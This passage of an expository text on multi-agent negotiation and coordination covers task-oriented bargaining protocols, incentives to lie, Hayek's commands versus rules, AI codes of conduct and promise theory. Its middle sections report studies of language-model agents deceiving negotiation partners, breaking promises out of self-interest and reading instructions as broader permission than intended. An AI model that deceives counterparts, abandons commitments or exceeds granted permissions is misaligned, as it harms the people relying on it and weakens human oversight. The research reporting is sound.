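Stability matters most in open systems, where newcomers bring strategies that nobody planned for, but it can conflict with efficiency. Two drivers approaching a junction can see each other's lanes but not how much the other cares about getting through first. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict mechanism with a tolerant one for encounters like this, where each agent alone knows what its goal is worth, and find the strict one more stable but less efficient.

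A rule that is simple on paper may still be hard to follow. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) examines second-price auctions in which the highest bid wins. Human bids were 9.3% away from truthful ones when bidders submitted a single sealed bid. When the price rose in steps and bidders only had to decide whether to stay in, the gap fell to 3.5% or 5.8%, depending on the version. The language model GPT-5-mini was 1.4% off with sealed bids, but it never completed the procedure in the step-by-step auctions, even though it stated the best strategy outright.

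### The deal with the highest product

Heron and Castle have no customer to pay them for honesty, so their protocol has to encourage it through the deals it allows. The protocols that Zlotkin and Rosenschein study choose the deal with the highest product of the agents' utilities. At the depot with parcels for the mill and the harbour, sending one van to each place gives utilities of 4 and 6, with a product of 24. Sending one van to both places gives 0 and 10, with a product of 0. The protocol therefore sends one van to each place, and a coin toss decides which van goes where.

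Multiplying the agents' utilities favours balanced deals. Unlike adding, it also picks the same deal whatever units each agent uses, because changing Heron's units scales every product by the same factor. John Nash showed that, for a continuous range of deals, this is the only rule that meets five conditions of fairness. The chosen deal must be individually rational and Pareto optimal, treat agents in identical positions alike, not depend on the units of utility, and stay the same if other deals become unavailable. Deals that assign whole parcels don't form a continuous range, but allowing lotteries over the parcels creates one.

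Agents can find this deal by bargaining. In the monotonic concession protocol, both propose a deal at the same time in each round, and neither may ask for more than it did before. They agree once one agent's proposal gives the other at least what it is asking for. If neither concedes in a round, they get the conflict deal. Two agents reach the highest product if the one less willing to risk a breakdown always concedes next.

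This works when each agent knows the other's tasks. When the agents can't see each other's parcels, they first declare their tasks, and the deal depends on what they declare.

### Hidden, phantom and decoy parcels

Suppose the depot is on a ring road 8 kilometres long. Heron has parcels for addresses at kilometre 1 and kilometre 5, and Castle has one for kilometre 4. Working alone, each firm would drive 8 kilometres. A single van could deliver all three parcels in one 8-kilometre lap.

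If both agents are honest, every division of the parcels leaves at least one firm with no saving, so the product of the firms' savings is always zero. The protocol breaks such ties by choosing the highest total saving, which means one van drives the whole lap and the other stays at the depot. A fair coin decides which van drives, so each firm's expected distance is 4 kilometres.

Now Heron's agent hides the parcel for kilometre 1. Delivering only the parcel for kilometre 5 would take Heron 6 kilometres, 3 out and 3 back, so Heron can refuse any deal that makes it drive the 8-kilometre lap. The only deal left that saves anything is for Castle to deliver both declared parcels. Castle would have driven 8 kilometres alone anyway, so it has no reason to refuse. Heron then drives 2 kilometres to deliver the hidden parcel, half of what it would have expected to drive if it had been honest.

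The lie works because there are only a few ways to divide the parcels. The protocol can instead require an all-or-nothing deal, in which a weighted lottery decides who delivers everything. Let p be the probability that Heron does so. On the declared tasks, Heron's utility is 6 − 8p and Castle's is 8 − 8(1 − p) = 8p, so the protocol maximises

8p(6 − 8p)

The two factors always add up to 6, so their product is highest when both are 3, which makes p = 3/8. Heron seems to have escaped some of the work, but it still has the hidden parcel. If it has to drive the lap, it delivers that parcel on the way. Otherwise it has to make a 2-kilometre trip when it could have stayed at the depot. Its expected cost is

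3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25

The lying agent would have expected to drive 4 kilometres if it had been honest, so it no longer gains by lying. The protocol removes the motive to lie, but an agent that lies anyway still hurts Castle, which now expects to drive 5 kilometres instead of 4.

The same calculation works for other encounters. If *a* and *b* are the declared costs of the two agents working alone, and *c* is the cost of doing everything, the first agent does everything with probability (c + a − b) / 2c.

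An agent can also invent a phantom task, which it could not produce if asked. In the earlier depot example, the mill is 3 kilometres north and the harbour 2 kilometres south. If both agents are honest, each has an equal chance of getting either destination, for an expected utility of 5. Now Heron's agent claims to have another parcel for a lighthouse 4 kilometres beyond the harbour. Castle won't go there, because the round trip is 12 kilometres and it could deliver its own parcels in 10. Heron is therefore certain to get the southern route. Its van turns round at the harbour, for a utility of 6, and Castle cannot tell whether the lighthouse parcel existed.

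Under an all-or-nothing deal, claiming extra work leaves Heron worse off. Heron has declared that it would drive 18 kilometres alone, so the formula gives it a 13/18 probability of doing everything. Even though it skips the lighthouse, it expects to drive 7.2 kilometres instead of 5. And with probability 5/18, Castle gets the whole load and asks for a parcel that Heron cannot hand over.

A decoy task is also false, but the agent can produce it on demand, for instance by putting an advertisement in an envelope. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, one agent's round costs 6, the other's costs 4 and a single round for both costs 7. If both are honest, each has an expected utility of 1.5. If the first agent instead claims to have a letter for an address that would add nothing to the cost of its own round but 2 to the joint round, doing everything appears to cost 9. The first agent's probability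 of having to do everything falls from 9/14 to 11/18, and if it does, it leaves out the decoy, so its actual cost is only 7. Its expected utility rises to 1.72, while the other agent's falls to 0.5.

The all-or-nothing rule does not stop this lie. Even if an agent knows only that its own tasks take more work than the other agent's, it can construct a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it.

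### Which lies pay in which domains

Whether a lie can pay depends on how costs combine. In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately:

c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y)

Vans that return to the depot meet this condition, because a van can always make one round and then the other. The condition fails if vans may stop at their last address. Suppose one address is 1 kilometre west of the depot and another is 1 kilometre east. A van drives 1 kilometre to reach either address alone, but 3 kilometres to visit both, because it has to come back past the depot.

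In a concave domain, extra tasks never add more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. If X is part of Y, then for any set of tasks Z,

c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X)

The decoy example breaks this rule because the extra letter adds nothing to the liar's own round but adds 2 to the larger joint round. Database queries are concave, and so are deliveries if the roads branch without forming a loop.

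In a modular domain, the only saving comes from tasks that appear in both sets:

c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y)

Sending faxes is modular if each destination needs only one connection, however many faxes go there. Deliveries are modular if every address has its own road from the depot. All modular domains are concave, and all concave domains are subadditive.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out which lies benefit the liar in at least one encounter, for each class under each of three kinds of deal.

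| Deals the protocol allows | Subadditive domains | Concave domains | Modular domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed divisions of the tasks | All three lies can pay | All three lies can pay | Only hiding can pay |
| All-or-nothing lotteries only | Decoys can pay, and phantoms risk exposure | No lie pays | No lie pays |
| Lotteries over any division | Hiding and decoys can pay, and phantoms risk exposure | Only hiding can pay | Only hiding can pay |

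Allowing more kinds of lottery can make honesty less attractive, because the protocol may choose a lottery that sends the liar past the address it hid. Limiting agents to all-or-nothing lotteries does not make them worse off on average, since in any subadditive domain one of these lotteries achieves the highest product of their utilities.

Designers therefore need to know the shape of the costs before they choose a protocol. Delivery costs in a city with ring roads are not concave, so decoys remain a threat there. If the firms could prevent decoys, perhaps by requiring a customer's signed order for every parcel, all-or-nothing lotteries and a large enough penalty for phantoms would make honesty each firm's best strategy.

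### Six assumptions

Zlotkin and Rosenschein set out the theory's six assumptions. Agents maximise expected utility, and each negotiation is independent of the others. Designers can convert utilities into common units. All agents can perform the same operations at the same cost. Agents keep their public commitments and cannot pay each other.

An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to risk. At the depot, a fixed split means driving 4 or 6 kilometres, while an all-or-nothing lottery means driving 0 or 10. Both average 5 kilometres. A cautious firm would prefer the split, but an agent can gain by lying under fixed splits.

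Language models do not reliably maximise utility either. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had each of five models bargain with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, each side named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's price reached the seller's, so an agent's stated price affected the deal it got, as in the first telephone auction. The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit and ran 80 trials per model in each condition.

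A judging model rated the better-informed agents' honesty at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. These agents did not profit from misleading the other side. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the available gain. The uninformed side opened with a demand beyond the informed side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, and the informed side conceded too much.

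Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. As a seller, it raised the price by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method. Its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points, although nothing in the training rewarded deception. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer traded at a loss. The researchers trained only one model, but the result suggests that as agents get closer to the theory's ideal of a utility maximiser, they will lie more wherever the protocol makes lying profitable.

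*PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between language models and found that telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share 3.23 percentage points larger. Agents that took larger shares also tended to have worse reputations. A bad reputation does no harm if each negotiation stands alone, as the theory assumes, but it could lose Heron future deals with Castle. But repeated meetings do not always favour honesty. Heron might hide its true costs today so that Castle cannot use them against it tomorrow, or refuse a good deal to look tough.

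Without common units, the protocol can still find the highest product, but nobody can tell whether the agents have gained equally. Ties also become a problem. On the ring road, honest agents toss a coin because either firm's lap saves a total of 8 kilometres. If Heron reported its savings in metres and Castle in kilometres, the protocol would count Heron's saving as 8,000 and Castle's as 8, so it would always send Castle.

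The equal-abilities assumption covers only the work itself. When agents bargain in ordinary language, their skill at it matters too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of being represented by the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5.

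For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. A protocol that calculates the deal from declared tasks would leave less room for differences in skill, but a firm with a weak agent might not notice that it needed such a protocol.

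A broken commitment also hurts the winner of a lottery. In the decoy example, the agent whose own round costs 4 may lose and have to make the joint round, which costs 7 even without the decoy. If it can back out, it will deliver only its own letters, and the winner, who stayed at the post office, will still have letters to deliver.

Language-model agents break agreements for more than one reason. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents discussed how to share a limited supply and then submitted their allocations. The allocations exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds, and a judging model found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of those rounds. The paper attributes this to models failing to apply the agreed quantities when deciding. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested one-off games with public but non-binding announcements and found that leading models readily broke their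 promises out of self-interest. Penalties can deter self-interested cheating, but they do little when an agent fails to apply what it agreed to.

Payments between agents would make more deals possible, but they also give sellers a reason to overstate their costs and buyers a reason to understate what they would pay. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite showing that, when each side knows only its own limit, no protocol can in general be voluntary, make honesty each side's best strategy and guarantee every worthwhile trade at the same time. The telephone auction avoids this problem because the customer accepts the lowest bid whatever it is, so only the carriers have private information that affects the deal.

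### More than two agents

Yagodnick and Rosenschein's *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends the theory to larger groups. The results about which lies can benefit an agent stay the same, but some agents may now do better by leaving the group.

Suppose Heron and Castle have parcels for the same two addresses, and a third firm has parcels for an address in another direction. Alone, the firms would pay 8, 8 and 6. One van could serve Heron and Castle for 8, or all three firms for 14, which saves 8. Choosing the deal with the highest product of the firms' savings divides this equally, so each firm saves 2⅔, and Heron and Castle save 5⅓ between them. If they left the third firm out, they could share the full 8. Even a modular domain does not remove this incentive to exclude the third firm.

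The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides the saving according to what each firm contributes. Each firm gets the average saving it adds when the firms join the group one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The third firm adds nothing and gets nothing, while Heron and Castle get 4 each and have no reason to leave. In concave domains, this division never gives any subgroup a reason to break away.

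Outside concave domains, there may be no way to divide the savings that keeps the group together. In another of Yagodnick and Rosenschein's examples, each of three agents could do its work alone for 4, any two could do their work together for 5, and all three could do it for 8. Each pair can therefore save 3, while the whole group saves only 4. Keeping every pair from leaving would require total savings of at least 4.5.

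## Commands and abstract rules

A negotiation protocol limits the deals that Heron's and Castle's agents can make, but lets each agent choose its own offers. Most of what the agents do, such as choosing streets, waiting for bays and answering customers, happens outside any negotiation. Someone has to decide how much of this to settle by command and how much to leave to the agents under general rules. Friedrich Hayek studied the same choice in human societies, and his answer depends on who knows what.

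### Hayek's two kinds of order

In *Kinds of Order in Society*, a reprinted essay from the 1960s, Hayek (1981) calls a group of people a society when their activities adjust to one another, so that each person knows roughly what to expect from the rest. This order can come about in two ways. Somebody can arrange the parts according to a plan, which produces an organisation. Or each part can respond to its own surroundings under common rules, forming a pattern that nobody arranged, which Hayek calls a spontaneous order.

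His physical example is a sheet of iron filings with a magnet underneath. Anyone who knows the laws of magnetism can predict the general shape of the curves the filings will form. In practice, nobody can predict where a particular filing will end up, because that depends on its weight, roughness and starting position. Similarly, no chemist could build a crystal by placing the molecules individually, but a chemist can create the conditions in which one forms, without controlling where each molecule goes.

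Organisations need rules too. Heron's dispatcher can assign a van to the northern round by command, but cannot foresee which customers will be out, so Heron also has a rule that an agent leaves a parcel with a neighbour if nobody is at home. Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, calls such rules subsidiary to commands, because they fill the gaps that commands leave. They apply to an agent because of the function somebody has given it, so the rule about neighbours does not apply to the agent that counts stock in Heron's warehouse. An agent also has to interpret its rules in the light of the organisation's purpose.

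The rules of a spontaneous order cannot rely on assigned functions or a shared purpose. They apply to everyone, or to whole classes of unnamed people, in an unknown number of cases. Hayek proposed the Greek names *nomos* for a universal rule of just conduct and *thesis* for a rule that applies to particular people or serves the rulers' ends, according to a summary by the IEA (1968), a London economics institute.

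| | Command | Rule of an organisation | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | A particular agent | Agents with a certain function | Everyone, or an open class |
| What it settles | An action or a result | The details of an assigned task | Limits on what anyone may do |
| Whether it serves a common purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example | Take parcel 614 to Mill Lane before noon | Leave the parcel with a neighbour if nobody is home | No van may stand in a bay for more than fifteen minutes |

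The word "spontaneous" describes the pattern, not the origin of the rules. Hayek accepts that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on rules that somebody designed, because the outcome would still depend on circumstances the designer did not know. His theory can therefore apply to software, where designers write many of the rules.

Not every set of rules produces a useful order. Gas molecules move according to regular laws and end up in disorder. If everyone in a society fled from everyone else, their behaviour would also be regular, but nobody could cooperate. People follow some useful rules out of habit or self-interest, but they would gain by breaking other rules, as the two firms would gain by double-parking. A spontaneous order of any size therefore usually needs an organisation, such as a government, to enforce its rules. Barry (1982) points out that Hayek did not regard such an order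 as completely self-correcting.

### The knowledge argument

Hayek's argument for relying on rules has five steps:

1. The best action for an agent depends on its particular circumstances, many of which only that agent knows.
2. An authority that issues commands can use only the facts that reach it and that it can take in.
3. If commands settled every action, the system would make no use of anything else its members knew.
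4. Under general rules, each agent can act on its own knowledge, while the limits they all observe make its behaviour predictable enough for others to plan around.
5. The more complex the order, the more of the relevant facts the authority will lack, and the more it has to rely on rules.

Suppose twenty vans are due to cross the city's bridge at ten o'clock, but more than ten will jam it. Waiting until eleven would cost $2 each for ten of the vans and $12 each for the other ten, which carry fresh food. Only the firms know which vans carry fresh food.

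If the council orders ten vans to wait, it has to pick them blindly. On average it will pick five of each kind, at a cost of 5 × 2 + 5 × 12 = $70. The council could instead make a rule that any van crossing at ten must pay $3. The ten vans that lose only $2 by waiting will then wait, at a total cost of $20. The others will pay $30 in total, but the council can spend that money on the road, whereas spoiled food benefits nobody.

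The council gives up some control in exchange. It cannot decide which vans cross, and a badly chosen charge will fail. At $1 all twenty vans will still cross at ten, and at $15 none will. But the council can adjust the charge by watching the bridge, without knowing any firm's costs.

Hayek was thinking of human planners, and a computer can take in far more facts than they can. Twenty agents could send it their waiting costs in less than a second. But a firm whose van could wait for $2 would have a reason to report $12, a problem that honest negotiation protocols try to solve. A well-designed central system might manage one bridge. Running a whole city would be harder, partly because the system's own decisions would keep changing the facts. Econlib's *The Power and Pervasiveness of Spontaneous Order* makes a related point about people, whose knowledge affects, and is affected by, other people's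 preferences.

Even if the knowledge argument is right, it shows only that rules can make use of facts that commands leave out, and the resulting order may still be bad. Econlib says it is controversial how far spontaneous orders are optimal, and lists conditions that support the case for markets, including enforceable property rights, freedom of contract and the rule of law. Hayek similarly writes that people's preference for a higher income will produce some kind of order but won't by itself make it beneficial.

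### Adding commands to a spontaneous order

Hayek accepts two ways of combining commands and general rules. An organisation can use commands for its main structure and rules for the details. Organisations can also be members of a larger spontaneous order, as Heron and Castle are in the city. But he argues that adding isolated commands to an order that rests on general rules can never help.

Suppose the council sees that bay 4 will be empty at half past ten and orders one of Heron's vans to use it then. The council does not know that the van was due at the railway station at that time to swap parcels with Castle. Castle's van waits for twenty minutes, leaves without the parcels and arrives late at the hospital. The order fills the bay but disrupts two delivery rounds, because the firms had fitted their actions to each other's using information the council did not have.

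Hayek concludes that an authority can improve a spontaneous order by revising its general rules, and can supplement the results by setting up its own organisations. For example, the council could shorten the parking limit or run a delivery service for hospitals.

"Never" is too strong. If the council learns of a gas leak in Mill Lane before any of the agents do, ordering a nearby van to stay away will help. Hayek's argument assumes that the agent knows more than the authority about what matters, and here the authority knows more. A defender of Hayek could reply that the council needs only a general rule that no van may enter a closed street, and a notice that Mill Lane is closed. Each agent can then find its own detour, which may be better than one the council would have chosen. This is a good reason to send agents information where possible. But if only one van is near the leak and has seconds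 to stop, telling it that the street is closed has the same effect as ordering it to stop.

### What a command picks and a rule removes

Wagner observes that most traditional software runs on commands. Programmers break a problem into smaller ones, write an exact procedure for each, and treat unpredictable behaviour as a fault to fix. Abstract rules, by contrast, only narrow an agent's options.

Suppose Heron's agent has six ways to deliver a parcel to Mill Lane. It can use bay 1 or bay 2, double-park, drive onto the pavement, put the parcel in a locker, or come back in the afternoon. A command to use bay 2 leaves it with one option, while rules against double-parking and driving on the pavement leave it with four. If a broken-down lorry blocks bay 2, the agent can't deliver the parcel as commanded, but under the rules it still has three options.

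Commands also become unmanageable as the number of relevant facts grows. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts could affect what a van should do, such as whether it is raining or whether the bay is free. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a complete list of commands needs an entry for each one. A rule that no van may enter a street beside a school while children are leaving depends on only two of the facts, and it applies in the quarter of the combinations (262,144) where both are true. Adding a twenty-first fact would double the list to 2,097,152 entries but would not change the rule.

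The comparison is not entirely fair, because the list would tell the van exactly what to do, while the rule only excludes one option. A designer could also write a general instruction, such as "if children are leaving the school, wait at the depot", which covers just as many combinations and specifies an action. Walsh and Brady, in *Intra-Firm Coordination through Rule-Following and the Emergence of Hierarchy*, accept both "if A, do B" and "if A, B is forbidden" as rules. So the rule is shorter than the list because it is general, not because it is a prohibition. A prohibition also lets the agent use what it knows to choose among the remaining options. If the agent knows of another street it could serve in the meantime, an instruction to wait at the depot would waste that knowledge.

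Wagner suggests giving software this freedom gradually. An agent would start with a role in solving a particular kind of problem, and commands would determine less of that role as the agent got better at following abstract rules. Eventually it might have clients instead of masters. He warns that a free agent has to understand more of its environment than a commanded one and may get lost.

### Task instructions and codes of conduct

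In 2026, agents built on language models work under both commands and rules. A user might command an agent to book two bays near Mill Lane for tomorrow morning and spend no more than $40. The model's developer has usually also written a general document about how its models should behave, whatever the task or user. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, OpenAI has a Model Spec, and Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct.

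OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. The Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules overriding the application developer's instructions, which override the user's. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions but relies mainly on explaining the values that Anthropic's model, Claude, should apply.

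Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it in an interview as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Its single overriding objective is to keep humans in meaningful control of AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It bars models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive cyber operations or trying to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. After a public consultation, the company planned to publish a revised version in late 2026 and use that version to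 guide its models from 2027.

The draft also ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Suppose Heron's agent has to deliver a parcel by noon, and the only free bay has a barrier that opens with a booking code. The agent has no booking, but it has found Castle's code in an old message. If the rules forbid using another firm's access codes, the agent has to report that the parcel will be late.

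Under Microsoft's draft, an agent may carry out a command only within the rules. This reverses the priority in Hayek's account of an organisation, where commands come first and rules fill the gaps. The draft's rules are more like the city's traffic law, under which Heron can choose where to send its vans but has no right to order one to drive on the pavement.

The code's prohibitions fit Hayek's idea of a general rule because they apply to an open class of situations and set no goal for the agent. In other respects, the code resembles the internal rules of an organisation. Microsoft chose human control as a purpose to guide how a model should read the rest of the document. The code also covers only Microsoft's models. If Castle's agent runs on another company's model, the two vans could follow different codes in the same street, and neither developer could write a code that binds both.

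### Applying a rule to a case

An agent has to work out what an abstract rule requires in the situation it faces. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. These laws also put a general rule above commands. Wagner cites a 1993 study of the laws by Clarke, who found that applying such rules is far from trivial for a machine.

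Suppose one of Heron's vans is carrying insulin to a patient on an icy day. It may hit a pedestrian if it drives fast, but the patient may go without medicine if it drives slowly. Asimov's first law forbids both harms but gives the agent no way to compare the two risks. A speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour on icy roads would be much easier to apply, but somebody would have to anticipate ice, and the limit would not help with floods.

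Language creates a similar trade-off. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, points out that a small vocabulary can give each signal a precise meaning but cannot express much, while a large one lets agents explain what they mean, though they may still understand the same words differently. For example, a code of conduct in ordinary language can mention almost anything, but two models may not interpret it the same way.

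Wagner identifies two difficulties for an agent guided only by abstract rules. It has to turn each rule into a more specific one for the situation, then choose among the actions the rule still allows. He proposes that agents learn to do this from experience. In his example, an agent finds unexpected digital watermarks in data it is downloading. Because it has met encoded data before, it recognises that the data may be someone's property and asks for permission. Learning everything by trial and error would be slow, so agents would also copy each other. Language models have made the first difficulty smaller because they can read a rule in ordinary language and apply it, though not always correctly, to a case that no programmer listed.

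Kundu, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic compared general and specific rules in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They trained chat models on feedback from other models, which judged answers by written principles. Some principles targeted specific problems, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. Another was roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised well from the general principle alone and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, which the principle did not mention. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

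The result supports using general principles for situations nobody foresaw and specific ones for harms designers already know about. It is weaker evidence about agents like Heron's, because the researchers studied what models said in conversation, not what they did in a shared environment. The experiment also did not test commands, since even the detailed principles applied to whole classes of conversations.

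Sometimes an agent understands a rule, but breaking it seems better in a particular case. Hayek argues that the agent should often follow the rule anyway, deliberately disregarding some of what it knows. Suppose a van can save one minute by unloading in an ambulance lane whenever the lane looks clear. Over 100 stops, this causes no delay 95 times and saves 95 minutes. Each of the other five times, the van blocks an ambulance that its agent could not have seen coming and delays it by 30 minutes, for a total loss of 150 minutes. The facts the agent can see favour breaking the rule at every stop, yet always following it gives a better result.

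This reasoning supports having agents fail a task rather than work around the rules, especially agents that see only a small part of their surroundings. Hayek's argument justifies ignoring only incidental facts, which don't change whether following the rule is probably better. If the police have closed the ambulance lane for the day, that does change the assessment, and a good rule would have an exception for it.

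### Whether orders are rules in disguise

Economists who have applied Hayek's ideas to firms disagree about how much commands matter. Walsh and Brady describe this dispute within the Austrian school, Hayek's tradition in economics. Some of its members argue that firms have to run mainly on rules because managers lack the knowledge to direct their staff in detail. Foss and Klein reply that if decentralising decisions always made better use of knowledge, large firms would have no reason to exist. Ioannides calls the firm a hybrid order, coordinated partly by commands and partly by rules. He also questions Hayek's view that rules in an organisation are subordinate to commands, and suggests that the reverse may have to be true.

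Walsh and Brady argue that many apparent commands are really rules combined with information. "Repair this hinge" can mean "if a hinge is broken, repair it" together with "this hinge is broken". They read a well-known example from the economist Ronald Coase the same way. In the example, an employee moves to another department because somebody orders it. The order may express a rule that staff in a quiet department should go where there is more work. If the manager would be annoyed to find the employee idle the next time things were quiet, the order was probably meant as a rule.

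Even armies leave room for judgement in their commands. In 1866 the Prussian general Moltke directed two armies towards the town of Gitschin, where they were eventually to meet. He added that whether they had to reach it would depend on events. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management, observed that people in the best organisations often disobey orders. In Walsh and Brady's reading, such disobedience does not harm coordination when the order conflicts with the rules everyone is following.

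Their reinterpretation can be taken too far. The order "Take parcel 614 to Mill Lane" could be rewritten as the rule "deliver whatever the dispatcher names, wherever the dispatcher names" plus a parcel number and an address, but the dispatcher would still be making the whole decision. Calling an order a rule is informative only if the agent could have worked out what to do from the rule and the facts. Walsh and Brady themselves accept that a firm may use both commands and rules.

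They do identify a practical problem, which is that someone who receives an order has to decide whether it applies once or every time the situation recurs, and can get this wrong either way. Software agents can also misjudge the scope of an instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving them broader permission than intended.

Hayek's strict separation of commands from general rules is therefore hard to maintain inside a firm. His argument against isolated commands is more convincing between firms, where the authority knows less about each agent's plans. The council that sent Heron's van to bay 4 could not have known about the parcel swap, but Heron's own dispatcher could have.

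### What an autonomous agent can promise

Commands and rules both depend on agents heeding them, but Burgess's promise theory starts from the possibility that agents will not. He developed it in 2004 to explain the behaviour of CFEngine, a system that manages computers in data centres through an autonomous agent on each machine. The theory's basic principle is that an agent can make promises only on its own behalf.

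Cooperation then requires two promises. One agent offers something, and the other promises to accept it. If Castle's agent offers to carry up to eight of Heron's parcels and Heron's agent agrees to hand over up to five, only the overlap of five parcels can move between them. In Burgess's notation, where *b* stands for what each agent promises,

b∩ = b₁ ∩ b₂

Burgess uses the term "imposition" for an attempt to make an agent accept something it has not agreed to. He compares this to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. The other person may not be looking, and may have no reason to catch it. The receiving agent therefore has the final say over whether an interaction works, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle.

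On this view, Heron's dispatcher can command Heron's agent only because the agent has, in effect, promised to follow the dispatcher's orders, but it has made no such promise to Castle. Authority therefore comes from followers who give up some of their autonomy. The theory helps explain why commands work badly in an open system, where most agents have made no promise to obey whoever gives the orders.

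It also creates a difficulty for abstract rules. A newcomer's agent has promised neither to respect the fifteen-minute parking limit nor to obey the council's commands. Burgess thinks that agents are more likely to respect constraints they have accepted voluntarily, and that a society can enforce laws only if most of its members more or less believe in them. Hayek would agree that people follow many rules without being forced to, but he insists that some rules need enforcement because each person would gain by breaking them.

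The council can still use barriers and fines on agents that have promised nothing. A fine can work on an agent that judges the rules foolish, provided its owner wants to avoid paying. Promise theory can describe that agent as choosing to comply, but the choice is voluntary only in a weak sense, and compliance will depend largely on the size of the fine.

Promise theory also implies limits on what a developer can promise when it publishes a code of conduct. Burgess defines an agent as something whose behaviour no outside influence can fully determine, and a language-model agent fits that description reasonably well. Microsoft can promise to train its models on its code of conduct and to test whether they follow it, but by Burgess's principle it cannot promise that every agent running on those models will comply.

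Promises become harder to manage when agents pass work to one another. Suppose one agent, Heron, sells a customer a delivery that another agent, Castle, will carry out. Heron cannot promise that Castle will deliver the parcel, but it can promise delivery on the condition that Castle does its part, and promise that it has accepted Castle's help. Castle must promise Heron that it will carry the parcel, and promise the customer that it will deliver what it receives. The customer must agree to accept delivery on these terms. For full assurance, each of the three parties needs to make promises to both of the others.

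Longer chains need many more promises. Burgess calculates that the effort needed for fully assured, continuous delivery grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, so doubling their number roughly quadruples it. Heron would also have trouble checking a long chain, because it might hear about a distant carrier's promise only through the carriers in between, and any of them could distort it. Burgess observes that people often decide to trust such a chain because tracking and verifying every promise would take too much effort.

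## What a role is and what it adds to rules

A role lets the firms write a rule for whoever is bay steward in a given month. A command could give Heron's agent the steward's rights and duties, but somebody would have to issue new commands whenever the job changed hands. A general rule would give those rights and duties to every agent in the city. Writers on coordination use the word "role" in at least three ways.

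### Three meanings of the word

Zlotkin and Rosenschein treat an agent's role as its part in a joint plan. Suppose three vans need a loading ramp that has room for two. Vans A and C each need the ramp for two periods, and van B needs it for three. In one plan, A and B start at once while C waits for two periods, loads beside B for one and finishes alone. If each period of waiting costs 1, C's role costs 2 and the others cost nothing. A and C need the ramp for the same length of time, so they could toss a coin to decide which of them takes the waiting role. Each agent commits only to its own goal and its own part. If one dropped out, the others would continue only if doing so still suited them.

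In an organisation as Hayek describes it, a role is a position to which someone appoints a member, and that position determines which rules apply to the member. Hayek thinks that in the most complex organisations, specific decisions do little more than assign people their functions, while rules govern how they perform those functions.

Multi-agent researchers treat a role as a bundle of rights and duties that any qualified agent can take on. *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) says a role's description should include the constraints an agent must satisfy to obtain the role, the benefits it gains and the responsibilities it takes on. An agent has to request the role. An agent that neither Heron nor Castle owns can therefore apply to be bay steward.

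If commands determine less of a role over time, as Wagner proposes, the role becomes a step between command and abstract rule. At first, the two firms might order the steward to give bay 2 to Castle at nine and to Heron at ten. Later they might require only that it fill every slot and give neither firm more than 60% of them in a week. Eventually they might ask for a fair allocation and leave the rest to the steward. Each step lets the steward use more of what it knows but makes its work harder to check, since the firms may disagree about what is fair even though anyone can count slots.

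The steward's role differs from an abstract rule in Hayek's sense, such as the fifteen-minute parking limit, no matter how few commands remain in it. The role gives its holder the goal of allocating the bays, and somebody has to decide who gets the job.

### Agent-Group-Role

*A meta-model for the analysis and design of organizations in multi-agent systems* (Ferber and Gutknecht, 1998) presents an early formal model of roles, Aalaadin, which is built from groups, roles and structures. A 2003 paper calls it Agent-Group-Role, or AGR. The model was a response to the common design in which any agent could contact any other and use its services. Each agent had to check for itself whom it was dealing with, which made fraud easy.

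AGR restricts contact through a few axioms:

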